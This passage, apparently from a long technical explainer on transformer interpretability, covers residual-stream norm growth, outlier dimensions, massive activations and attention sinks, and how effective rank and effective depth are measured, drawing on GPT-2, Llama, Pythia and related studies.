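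The erasure was imprecise, as the hypothesis predicts. In the middle half of the samples, the heads removed between 70% and 113% of the write, so they often left a remainder and sometimes overshot. Other causes could produce the same spread, and the study covers a single head in a single small model. Still, it shows that a model with LayerNorm can cancel most of a write. Norm growth would have reduced the write much less over this distance. At GPT-2 small's average rate of 1.21 per block, two blocks of growth only reduce a write's relative size to 68% of its original value.

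### How far early writes fade

Growth has a larger effect over many layers. A write of norm 5 is 5% of the length of a stream of norm 100. If the stream grows by a factor of 1.05 per layer, its norm after 30 layers is 100 × 1.05³⁰ ≈ 432, and the write, still of norm 5, is about 1.2% of that. At this rate, a write's share halves every 14 layers. In GPT-2 small, the share would halve in fewer than four blocks, and a write from the first block would keep about an eighth of its initial share by the end.

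A write can still be readable when it makes up only a small share of the stream. In GPT-2 XL, where the normalised stream has norm 40, a component with a 5% share has length 2.0 and one with a 1.2% share has length 0.46. A neuron that reads exactly this direction can make up the difference with a weight 4.3 times as large. How well it can read the component depends on how much other content lies along the same direction, which the norm of the whole stream doesn't measure.

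The effective layer horizon is a proposed measure of how much the later layers of a model still use early writes. It is the smallest number k for which the model still works about as well when each layer reads only the writes of the last k layers. In an initial experiment, GPT-2 small seemed too small to have one. In GPT-2 XL, the loss was nearly 9 at the smallest k and fell smoothly towards its normal value of 3.14 as k grew, most steeply between 10 and 25.

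The experiment does not establish that layers need only about the last 25 writes, because a horizon of 25 changes nothing for the first 25 layers, which have no older writes to lose. More than half of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers therefore run normally at that setting. A fairer test would restrict only the layers after a fixed point, such as layer 20, but it would not test the earlier ones. Removing old writes also reduces the stream's norm, so LayerNorm scales up what remains, and this change of scale may cause part of the extra loss.

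Dilution alone would also predict a weaker effect. If the norm grows by a factor of 1.045 per layer, a write still has a third of its initial share after 25 layers, which is hardly negligible. Experiments on Llama 3.1 70B support this. When *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* removed one layer's write from the inputs of later layers, some distant layers reacted strongly.

### Whether growth weakens deep layers

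If early writes fade, the latest layers might seem to gain influence. The usual concern is the opposite: a late layer must move a much longer vector, so its own write may have little effect. *Mix-LN* (2024) and Sun and colleagues express this concern through the derivative of a sublayer f, with z = LayerNorm(x):

∂y/∂x = I + (∂f/∂z)(∂z/∂x)

The identity matrix I comes from the stream passing through unchanged, and the second term comes from the sublayer. Because LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation σ of the coordinates, ∂z/∂x is proportional to 1/σ. In GPT-2 small, the growth of σ between the first block and the last is enough to make the second term about eight times smaller. If σ keeps growing, the derivative approaches the identity, so a small change in the sublayer's input passes through almost unchanged.

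Sun and colleagues call this the curse of depth. Assuming that stream vectors and weights follow independent normal distributions with mean zero, they show that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. Their upper bound on the derivative across the whole network is a product with one factor per layer, 1 + A/σ + B/σ², where A and B are constants. If the variance grows exponentially, the factors approach 1 so quickly that the bound stays below a fixed limit at any depth, but if it grows linearly, the bound keeps rising as layers are added.

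The argument assumes that A and B are the same for all layers, but in GPT-2 XL, later sublayers produce longer outputs from inputs of the same length, which can offset the division by σ. The independence assumption also conflicts with measured correlations between writes. The argument therefore describes what happens if the weights don't grow enough to offset the growth of the stream. Weight decay makes that more likely, and the small relative writes in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B suggest that it happens in some models.

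To test the effect directly, Sun and colleagues removed layers one at a time. In Llama 2, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, removing a single deep layer barely changed scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In BERT-Large, a post-LN model, the deep layers mattered more than the early ones. Two versions of LLaMA-130M that differed only in the placement of normalisation showed the same contrast. In the pre-LN version, removing almost any layer after the first made little difference on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But models of this size score fairly close to chance on ARC-Easy, so their scores can't fall much. A pre-LN version with 250 million parameters scored only 40% even after fine-tuning, and guessing gives about 25%.

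*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained pre-LN models that differed only in depth, from 12 to 32 layers. The deeper ones ended with higher variance and made less use of each layer. Even so, skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changes the model's prediction for the current token as much as skipping an earlier layer does, though it barely affects what later layers compute. These late layers seem to refine the prediction largely independently of one another.

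### Three ways to limit growth

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the output of each LayerNorm in layer l by 1/√l. A sublayer in layer 16 therefore receives an input with a quarter of the norm and tends to add less to the residual stream. In LLaMA-130M, this kept the variance in the last layer to about 25 instead of 175. Perplexity fell in all four model sizes they tested, for instance from 17.02 to 15.71 at 1 billion parameters. The loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on 20 billion tokens fell from 2.69 to 2.50.

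Part of the gain disappears against a stronger baseline. Scaled initialisation, which GPT-2 also used, starts training with smaller output weights in deeper models. The perplexities that Sun and colleagues report for this comparison are:

| Training method | 130M parameters | 250M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pre-LN | 26.73 | 21.92 |
| Scaled initialisation | 26.04 | 20.98 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 25.76 | 20.35 |
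| Both | 25.80 | 20.79 |

At 130 million parameters, LayerNorm Scaling improves on plain pre-LN by 0.97 but on scaled initialisation by only 0.28. It is also unclear whether the gain comes from better use of deep layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested the method at 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and found that computation moved towards earlier layers, with no improvement in three measures of how much a model uses its depth.

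Another remedy normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream:

h ← h + Norm(f(Norm(h)))

Kim and colleagues call this arrangement Peri-LN. A sublayer can no longer lengthen its write through larger weight matrices, only through the gain of the output normalisation. If the writes have constant size and are uncorrelated with the stream, the variance grows linearly with depth. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves that even with correlated writes, the variance grows at most quadratically with depth, so the norm grows at most linearly. Pre-LN has no such limit.

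Kim and colleagues trained each design with five random seeds on 30 billion tokens. At 400 million parameters, Peri-LN reduced the loss from 3.43 to 3.34 and raised the average score on five benchmarks from 49.7% to 51.6%. At 1.5 billion, the loss fell from 3.29 to 3.18 and the score rose from 53.7% to 56.6%. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 also normalise their sublayer outputs, which may be why Dhor and Chen found much less growth in Gemma-2-2B than in GPT-2 small.

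Figliolia and Millidge store the stream's direction and length separately. Their first version multiplied each sublayer's output by the stream's current norm. It was unstable because the outputs pointed largely along the stream early in training, so the growth compounded from layer to layer. The final version removes the part of the output that lies along the stream and rescales the rest to norm √d. It then multiplies the result by a factor a, which depends on the input and has a learned maximum, and adds it to the normalised stream. Each write is orthogonal to the stream, so it increases the norm by a factor of exactly √(1 + a²). A separate number records the accumulated length and controls how confident the prediction is at the output.

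They compared this norm-agnostic design with a standard one in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (here, about 150 million of 900 million). The models had 18 to 40 layers. In the 18-layer model, the norm was about 120 times lower than in the standard version. The norm-agnostic models had lower loss at every depth, with the largest gains in the deepest models. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, rose from 50.8% to 51.7% with 18 layers and from 51.5% to 53.4% with 40. Results on other benchmarks were mixed, and the 40-layer model's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 58.7% to 57.1%.

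### Growth as a code for depth

Srivastava and Kanan interpret the LayerNorm gains as a code for the layer's position, and the growing norm as a reflection of that code rather than a defect. In their 16 models, the gains grow with depth and gradually change direction. In Llama 2 7B, the gain vectors trace an arc of about 143 degrees when projected onto a plane. About 99% of the coordinates follow one common upward curve, and the remaining 1% account for most of the rotation.

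Their method, LayerRoPE, builds such a code into the model. All layers share one gain vector at each point where a sublayer reads or writes, and a few learned numbers determine how the model scales and rotates that vector with depth. After training, the deeper sublayers read a smaller input, as with LayerNorm Scaling, but the model amplifies their writes, so the stream grows more than usual. At 1.3 billion parameters, its variance ends up 4 times as high as in the pre-LN model and 14 times as high as with LayerNorm Scaling.

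The results at this size, after training on about 107 billion tokens, were:

| Design | Average accuracy on eight tasks | Perplexity on LAMBADA, a last-word prediction test |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 48.0% | 21.0 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 50.9% | 16.7 |
| Peri-LN | 51.6% | 15.7 |
| LayerRoPE | 52.6% | 14.0 |

Srivastava and Kanan tuned each design's learning rate on models of up to 554 million parameters and extrapolated it to this size. They also trained narrow models of 18 to 111 million parameters with 48 to 512 layers. LayerRoPE had the lowest loss throughout and kept improving almost steadily with depth. Pre-LN stopped improving after 256 layers, while Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96.

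These comparisons are strong evidence that a large residual stream norm is not harmful in itself. LayerNorm Scaling reduces the norm and LayerRoPE increases it, yet both improve on pre-LN at 1.3 billion parameters. Both methods give deep sublayers smaller inputs, but this may not be the cause of the improvement, because the learned gains in models with LayerNorm Scaling largely undo the fixed reduction.

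The evidence that trained models use the gains as a code is weaker. Each layer has its own weights, so it doesn't need a signal for its position. A researcher can recover a layer's index from any quantity that changes steadily with depth, whether or not the model uses it. A simpler explanation for the growing gains is that later sublayers need longer outputs to affect a longer stream, and larger gains provide them. This doesn't explain the rotation. In a Peri-LN model with 134 million parameters, adding only the depth-dependent rotation reduced the loss from 3.072 to 3.053, and adding only the scaling reduced it to 3.035. But a benefit from building rotation into a new model doesn't show what rotation does in models that develop it during ordinary training.

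## The few coordinates and the first token that dominate the norm

The norm is the square root of the sum of squared coordinates, so a few very large coordinates can determine it almost entirely. If a vector has 767 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 50, its squared norm is 767 + 2,500 = 3,267. Its norm is about 57, and the large coordinate supplies 77% of the squared norm. Doubling that coordinate raises the norm to 104, whereas doubling all the others raises it only to 75. A curve of norm growth for such vectors would therefore mostly show changes in a single coordinate.

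The first token can also inflate the mean norm over tokens, especially in short texts. If it has norm 3,000 and every other token has norm 100, the mean is 390 for a ten-token prompt and 103 for a thousand-token text.

### Outlier dimensions in GPT-2 small

Conjecture looked at the first 64 of GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates over the first 64 tokens of a text. Two coordinates, one positive and one negative, stood out across tokens and blocks. In GPT-2 medium, the values other than the outliers roughly follow a normal distribution.

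The number of outlier dimensions depends on the definition. Elhage and colleagues counted a coordinate if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a test batch, and found 20 to 60 among the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model. That threshold would be useless in the last blocks of GPT-2 small, where the coordinates have a standard deviation of nearly 16, so most would exceed 6 on some token. Another approach measures how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine similarity between tokens.

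The vectors (100, 3, −2, 1) and (100, −3, 2, −1) have the same first coordinate and opposite values in the other three. Their dot product is 10,000 − 9 − 4 − 1 = 9,986 and each has a squared norm of 10,014, so their cosine is 0.997, but it is −1 if the first coordinate is removed.

Standardising keeps the coordinate but puts it on the same scale as the others. We subtract each coordinate's mean over a large set of tokens and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose the first coordinate has mean 80 and standard deviation 20, and the others have mean 0 and standard deviation 2:

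| Treatment | First vector | Second vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (100, 3, −2, 1) | (100, −3, 2, −1) | 0.997 |
| Subtract the mean | (20, 3, −2, 1) | (20, −3, 2, −1) | 0.93 |
| Standardise | (1, 1.5, −1, 0.5) | (1, −1.5, 1, −0.5) | −0.56 |
| Remove the first coordinate | (3, −2, 1) | (−3, 2, −1) | −1 |

Subtracting the mean changes little here, because the first coordinate still varies ten times as much as the others.

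Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that this happens in real models. The cosine of u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(|u||v|), so one can average each term over many token pairs. They did this for 500,000 random pairs from Wikipedia articles. Their GPT-2 has 12 layers and 768 coordinates, which makes it GPT-2 small:

| Layer | Mean cosine | Share of the largest coordinate | Share of the top three |
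|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.484 | 5% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.626 | 32% | 64% |
| 6 | 0.485 | 35% | 74% |
| 11 | 0.640 | 28% | 81% |
| 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% |

In layer 12, three of the 768 coordinates contribute about 0.86 of the mean cosine of 0.885. If all coordinates contributed equally, three would account for 0.4% of it. A few coordinates also dominate in BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet models of the same width and depth. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates that contributed most, the mean cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four models.

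They also compared the models' vectors with human ratings of how similar two words are. With the raw vectors, the last layers seemed to have lost much of the words' meaning. After standardisation, late layers matched the ratings about as well as middle layers, or better. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in GPT-2's last layer, where the dominant coordinates also vary widely.

Covariance matrices, which record how coordinates vary individually and together, are even more sensitive to large coordinates. A coordinate with 50 times the standard deviation of the others has 2,500 times their variance. In Pythia 12B, a much larger model, two outlier dimensions introduced at a single layer dominate the covariance. Comparing the covariance matrices of two layers then mostly shows whether both layers have those two outliers. The effective rank of the activations, which measures how many directions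 carry most of their variation, can also be misleadingly low.

### Zeroing the outliers

A coordinate can dominate cosine similarity without much influence on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed single coordinates in GPT-2's last layer and measured the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. Zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions.

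Conjecture, by contrast, states that zeroing outliers in the GPT-2 family has a large effect on the loss, but doesn't quantify or explain the effect. The difference may be partly due to the layer where the outliers are zeroed, since a change in an early block affects every later sublayer, while a change after the last block affects only the output step.

The effect of removing a coordinate also depends on how it is removed. Timkey and van Schijndel set the coordinate's LayerNorm gain and bias to zero. This removes it from the normalised output, but the coordinate still counts towards the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by. Zeroing the coordinate in the residual stream also changes that standard deviation. In the opening example, zeroing the coordinate of size 50 in the stream makes the other 767 about twice as large after normalisation. The resulting damage could come from this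 change of scale as much as from the loss of whatever the coordinate encoded.

### The first token's norm curve

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value is 2,622 and the median is 0.2. An outlier dimension is large at most tokens, but massive activations occur at only a few. None of the 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B or the 25 in LLaMA2-13B had massive activations. Outlier dimensions and massive activations may be harder to separate in GPT-2 small, where the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity often take unusual values at the first position or at full stops.

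In GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first token. Sun, Chen and colleagues note that earlier work found values of up to 3,000 in the model's penultimate layer. A single coordinate of 3,000 is nearly seven times the typical norm of a whole stream vector after the last block, which is about 440.

The first token's norm therefore changes across layers differently from the norms of other tokens. In most of the models that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined, massive activations appear within the first few layers, stay nearly constant through the middle of the network and shrink at the end, and the first token's norm rises, levels off and falls with them. The 2023 measurements of GPT-2 XL show the same early jump at the first position.

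In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the rise and the fall to a few sublayers in Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 2 writes the huge values, and the MLP in layer 31 cancels them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. The sublayers in between typically write values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these coordinates.

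The first token can attend only to itself, so if every text begins with the same marker, the stream at that position is identical each time. Later layers can then learn the exact amount to subtract, which allows such accurate cancellation even if LayerNorm generally makes old content hard to erase.

The MLPs in these larger models multiply two linear functions of their input. For the affected coordinates, the output is roughly λ(s·h)², where h is the normalised input, s a fixed direction and λ a large constant, so doubling s·h quadruples the output. Nearly the same s applies to all affected coordinates, so they become large together. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single input coordinate of this MLP controls whether a token develops massive activations. GPT-2's MLPs have no such product, so its massive activations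 must arise somewhat differently.

### Attention on the first position

Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. In many models, much of the weight collects on the first token, which every later token can attend to. Researchers call this an attention sink.

Massive activations help create the sink in LLaMA2-7B. They first appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. They have this effect through normalisation. If two of 4,096 coordinates have sizes 2,600 and 1,500, the root mean square is about 47, so normalisation shrinks a typical value of 0.2 to 0.004. The normalised vector is dominated by those two coordinates and is nearly the same for every text. A head that attends to this token therefore adds nearly the same vector each time, like a fixed bias.

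Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the massive activations at the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-13B, setting them to zero raised the perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729, while setting them to their average values left it at 4.88. The model depends on these values being large, but not on how they vary between texts. These results come from models about 50 to 100 times the size of GPT-2 small.

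### Why outliers lie along coordinates

An explanation has to account for both why the stream contains such large components and why they lie along single coordinates. The evidence for the optimiser's role mainly concerns their alignment with single coordinates. In 768 dimensions, a component of length 100 in a random direction would add only about 3.6 to a typical coordinate, and no coordinate would stand out.

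Elhage and colleagues measured alignment with the axes by kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for normally distributed values and higher if a few values are extreme. In addition to rotating a finished model, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the sublayers. In the first, all sublayers used the same rotation. The stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but the outliers reappeared along the axes in which the sublayers computed. In the second, each read and write had its own rotation, and the outliers almost vanished everywhere. Both models predicted text about as well as the original, so good performance does not require axis-aligned outliers. They seem to emerge when many layers share the same axes.

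*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* compares 12-million-parameter models trained with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Despite its low kurtosis, the SGD model could still have large components in directions that mix many coordinates, and these could make cosine similarities misleadingly high.

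Which coordinates dominate is largely a matter of chance. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared training runs with different random seeds. At the token that attracts attention, three versions of Pythia 410M had no coordinate in common among their three largest. In one of these runs, the three coordinates that ended up largest were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

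### LayerNorm and the scale of the other coordinates

LayerNorm's learned gains and biases are a plausible source of the outlier coordinates because they act on each coordinate separately. Conjecture found outliers among these parameters in block 5 of GPT-2 medium, and many of the outlying gains were close to zero. Elhage and colleagues still found outlier coordinates in a model with a single LayerNorm gain, so separate gains are not necessary to produce them, but they may amplify outliers that have another cause.

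Outliers could also be useful because of LayerNorm. A large coordinate increases the divisor, which shrinks the other coordinates. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that models use outliers to control this scale, and reports that removing them without compensation harms performance. After normalisation, the gain suppresses the outlier itself. Small gains like those in GPT-2 medium would fit this account, but Conjecture did not show that these small gains are on the same coordinates as the outliers.

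*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) traces last-layer outlier dimensions in many modern models to a tendency to predict common words. The other dimensions counteract this tendency when a rarer word fits the context.

### Unused attention and the gradients it collects

If massive activations give heads a place for unused attention, an explicit alternative should make them unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2, a small-model experiment on about 2 billion tokens:

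| Change to the model | Massive activations |
|---|---|
| None | Present |
| A learned token at the start of every text | Present |
| A learned key and value for each head | Absent |
| An extra key and value fixed at zero | Present |
| An extra learned feature in the queries and keys | Present |
| A learned vector added to each head's output | Present |

The version with learned keys and values predicted text as well as the standard one, and most of its attention went to the added vectors. Massive activations still formed in the version with a zero key and value, even though its heads could attend to something that contributes nothing. They also formed in the version with a constant output vector. Heads seem to use both an adjustable place to put attention and an adjustable value there, but there were too few training runs to establish this for transformers in general.

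*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that the large norm has a different function, which is to prevent very large gradients during training. A token that many later tokens attend to receives gradients from all of them. Normalization divides these gradients by the size of the token's stream vector, as it does in the curse of depth, so a larger vector makes them smaller.

McClendon and colleagues tested this relationship in a model with 51 million parameters. They zeroed large coordinates one at a time and found that the gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so the protection came from many coordinates together. The result may not hold in fully trained Pythia models, where a few coordinates are much larger relative to the rest.

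### Training models without outliers

Changing the optimiser can help prevent outliers well beyond toy scale. McClendon and colleagues describe a 2025 project, Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, that trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens without the usual outliers. It replaces Adam with Muon, an optimiser that does not favour individual coordinates. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon alone is not enough. The full method also changes the normalisation, because separate gains for each coordinate can amplify outliers. This result supports the view that both the optimiser and LayerNorm contribute to outliers.

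Massive activations and attention sinks can also occur separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that a different arrangement of normalisation suppresses massive activations but preserves attention sinks, and that either can be suppressed without making the model worse at predicting text. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* found that removing outliers was harmful, but also that learned parameters can take over their effect on scale. The two papers' findings would fit together if a model needs some way to control the scale of its normalised stream but doesn't need huge coordinates to do it.

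Weight decay can limit outliers without changing the architecture. Continuing to train McClendon and colleagues' small models with weight decay reduced the overall activation scale, while continuing without it let the scale keep rising. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so quadrupling λ would roughly halve the peak. Adam works against weight decay because it rescales each weight's update separately. In Pythia 410M, the raw gradients on the weights that write the largest coordinates were far too weak to offset the decay, but this rescaling amplified them enough to keep those coordinates large.

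## How many dimensions the activations occupy

A stream vector in GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, but the vectors that actual text produces might all lie close to a subspace of 50 dimensions. To check, we can take the stream vectors of many tokens at one layer and stack them as the rows of a matrix X, with n rows and d columns. Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors this matrix into three:

X = UΣVᵀ

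The columns of V are orthogonal directions in the residual stream. The diagonal of Σ contains a singular value σᵢ for each direction, in decreasing order, and σᵢ² is the sum of all tokens' squared components along direction i. Each row of U contains one token's components along these directions, each divided by its σᵢ. For example, four tokens with the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) give singular values of √18 ≈ 4.24 and √2 ≈ 1.41.

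Principal component analysis (PCA) is the same calculation after subtracting the mean vector from every row. The columns of V are then the principal components, and the variance along component i is λᵢ = σᵢ²/n, an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. In the example the mean is zero, so SVD and PCA give the same result, and the first component accounts for 18/20 = 90% of the variance.

### Three summaries of one spectrum

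Researchers usually reduce the list of singular values to one number. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is k, so *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) interprets it as a count of equally active dimensions. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) also applies the ratio to weight matrices, with σᵢ² in place of λᵢ.

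Effective rank is the exponential of an entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of direction i in the total. Some papers compute the shares from the singular values, as σᵢ/Σσⱼ, and others from their squares, as σᵢ²/Σσⱼ². For k equal values both versions again give k. For uneven values the results differ:

| Singular values | Participation ratio | Effective rank from σ | Effective rank from σ² |
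|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 1.06 | 2.21 | 1.18 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2.54 | 3.60 | 2.94 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Squaring gives large values more weight, so the unsquared version is highest in the first two rows. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) adds that entropy is more sensitive than the participation ratio to a long tail of small eigenvalues. Removing the single large value from the first row leaves the data with one fewer direction but raises all three summaries to 3.

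Another approach is to count the directions above a threshold, but the count depends on the threshold chosen. *CAST* (2025) counts the singular values above a cut-off in GPT-2. In layer 3, the count falls from 507 to 64 as the cut-off rises from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹, while in layers 0 and 1 it stays at about 763. These counts seem to describe the transformation each layer applies rather than the activations, but counts for activations also depend on the threshold. Published ranks are comparable only if they use the same definition and preprocessing.

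### Preprocessing

Centring can change the measured dimension more than any real difference between models. Suppose the stream vectors have a mean of length 10 and have variance 1 along each of three directions, one of which is the direction of the mean. With centring, the participation ratio is 3. Without it, the first eigenvalue is 101 instead of 1, and the ratio falls to 1.04.

GPT-2 small comes close to this case. For vectors of length 1, the squared length of the mean vector equals the average cosine over all pairs. Timkey and van Schijndel found a mean cosine of 0.885 in the last layer, so when the vectors are scaled to length 1, at least 88.5% of their summed squares lies along one direction. Their uncentred participation ratio therefore can't exceed 1/0.885² = 1.28, however the remainder is spread over the other 767 directions.

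The measured dimension also depends on which tokens the mean is taken over. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) subtracts the mean over the tokens of a single prompt, which removes whatever those tokens have in common. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) pool tokens from many sequences, so differences between sequences also count. If two prompts each vary along a single direction and these directions are orthogonal, each prompt's centred activations have rank 1, but the pooled activations have rank at least 2.

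Normalising each vector to the same length stops a few long vectors from dominating the participation ratio. Two orthogonal vectors with norms 10 and 1 have an uncentred participation ratio of 1.02, which becomes 2 once both have length 1. Normalising is suitable for studying what the sublayers read, since LayerNorm discards length. It doesn't remove outlier dimensions, which remain large relative to the other coordinates.

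The first token needs separate treatment because its norm is very large in many models. For example, 128 tokens might have mutually orthogonal vectors, the first with norm 3,000 and the others with norm 100. Without centring, the participation ratio is then 1.3. The effective rank is 2.6 if computed from squared singular values and 82 if computed from unsquared ones. Dropping the first token raises all three values to 127.

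Pooling several layers causes a similar distortion. In GPT-2 small the typical norm grows from about 55 after the first block to 440 after the last, so the last block contributes 64 times as much to the summed squares. A rank for the pooled data would mostly describe the final blocks. Sample size also limits the rank, because n centred vectors span at most n − 1 dimensions. Activations from a 50-token prompt therefore can't have a rank above 49 in any model.

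Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, make yet another choice. They average the ordered singular values over 300 long texts and three training runs, then compute one effective rank from the averaged list. The four studies of the stream named so far therefore use four different measures:

| Study | Tokens in one matrix | Summary | Centring |
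|---|---|---|---|
| *Off-Axis, On Purpose* | Stream vectors at one layer | Participation ratio | Yes |
| Eliasof | One prompt | Effective rank from σ² | Over the prompt |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Many sequences, without the first token | Components needed for 80% or 95% of the variance | Over all sequences |
| Tokui and colleagues | One prompt, spectra averaged afterwards | Effective rank from σ | None described |

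### Profiles over the layers

In toy models, the way effective rank changes across layers depends on the training data. *Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) compares small transformers with MLP-only models on sequences with short-range or long-range correlations. On short-range data, the transformer's effective rank rises from 15.5 to 20.2 at the first layer and then falls to 2.7. On long-range data, it rises from 12.9 to 25.4 at the first layer and stays near 25. The MLP-only model compresses at every layer and ends at an effective rank of about 1.8 on both kinds of data.

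The extra dimensions are useful on the long-range data. The transformer's loss there is 0.195 nats below the entropy of the stationary distribution, which is the lowest loss possible without context. The MLP-only model has no access to other positions, and its loss is 0.017 nats above that entropy.

Pythia 410M has a different profile. Eliasof studied it along with 13 other models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families, on prompts from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. In every model, effective rank falls to a minimum somewhere in the middle of the network and rises again towards the end. The profile is flat before training, so training produces the dip.

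Eliasof interprets this as compression followed by comparison of the answer options. Late in the network, the covariance between tokens follows the parts of the prompt, such as the context and each option. The answers also become usefully distinguishable only well after the minimum.

The first token could produce much of the same curve. Eliasof's measure includes every position in the prompt, and in many models the first token's norm is huge in the middle layers and shrinks at the end. By the arithmetic above, one such vector can push an effective rank based on squares down to 2 or 3. Gahtan and colleagues cite 2026 work by Queipo-de Llano and colleagues that attributes massive first-token activations and the mid-network fall in rank to the same mechanism. Repeating the measurement without the first token would show how much of the dip comes from the rest of the prompt.

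The toy models also suggest that attention sublayers raise the rank of the activations and MLP sublayers lower it. *Relevant and Irrelevant* attributes the rise at the first layer to attention, whose outputs span a larger subspace than its inputs. The models without attention only compress the activations.

Attention can raise the rank even though averaging makes vectors more alike. In a normal transformer, the skip connection adds the average to the old vector instead of replacing it. If two tokens hold (1, 0) and (0, 1) and each adds the average of both, they become (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), which still span two dimensions. If the average replaced the old vectors, both tokens would hold (0.5, 0.5). *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) proves that a network of attention alone loses rank extremely fast with depth, and finds rapid collapse in BERT, Albert and XLNet after removing their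 skip connections.

Attention can raise the rank even if its outputs occupy relatively few dimensions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measures what share of an activation's dimensions a model needs to recover 99% of the loss incurred by zeroing the activation. The share is 39.1% for attention outputs and 95.3% for MLP outputs.

The two findings are compatible because effective rank measures how evenly variance is spread. Suppose the stream has variances of 9 and 1 along two directions, which gives a participation ratio of 1.22. An attention write with variance 4 along the second direction has rank 1 but raises the ratio to 1.85. An MLP write with variance 9 along the first direction lowers it to 1.11. Both calculations assume the writes are uncorrelated with the stream.

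Head size also affects the profile. Tokui and colleagues trained models of 0.6 billion parameters that differed only in how they divided attention among heads, and recorded the stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP. Models with fewer, wider heads generally had higher effective ranks, particularly in layers 7 to 19. The difference was already present after ordinary pretraining on texts of 4,096 tokens, and it persisted when further training on long texts left the attention matrices unchanged. Wider heads improved retrieval from long texts, but the experiment doesn't show that the higher rank caused this.

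### Effective depth

The effective depth of Gahtan and colleagues is a similar count, with layers in place of directions. Its formula is

D = L / (1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

where ρ(k) is the mean CKA similarity of layers that are k apart, and the sum runs from 1 to L − 1. For two layers this reduces to 2/(1 + ρ(1)).

The reference value of 2L/(L + 1) assumes equally large, uncorrelated writes. The stream after layer m contains m such writes and shares ℓ of them with the stream after an earlier layer ℓ, so the two streams have a CKA similarity of ℓ/m. For two layers, the similarity is 1/2 and the effective depth is 1.33. Averaging over all pairs of layers gives the general formula, which stays below 2 for any L.

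A network in which each layer writes something entirely new would score just under 2, so a low score is not evidence that a model wastes its layers. Gahtan and colleagues found values between 1.15 and 2.30 in models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, but these values do not mean that the models use only one or two layers.

Preprocessing affects this result too. Gemma 3 12B was the only model above the reference, by 17.6%. When Gahtan and colleagues excluded the first token, normalised each token's vector or removed the strongest principal components, it fell to between 27% and 42% below the reference. Excluding the first token also moved Llama 3.1 8B from 24% below the reference to 41% below.

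They also tested the cause in a 12-block model by reducing how much of the stream each layer passes on. Small reductions left the ratio of effective depth to number of layers unchanged, and reductions large enough to raise it substantially also broke training. This supports the explanation that accumulation itself keeps the ratio low.

### Toy models that track a hidden state

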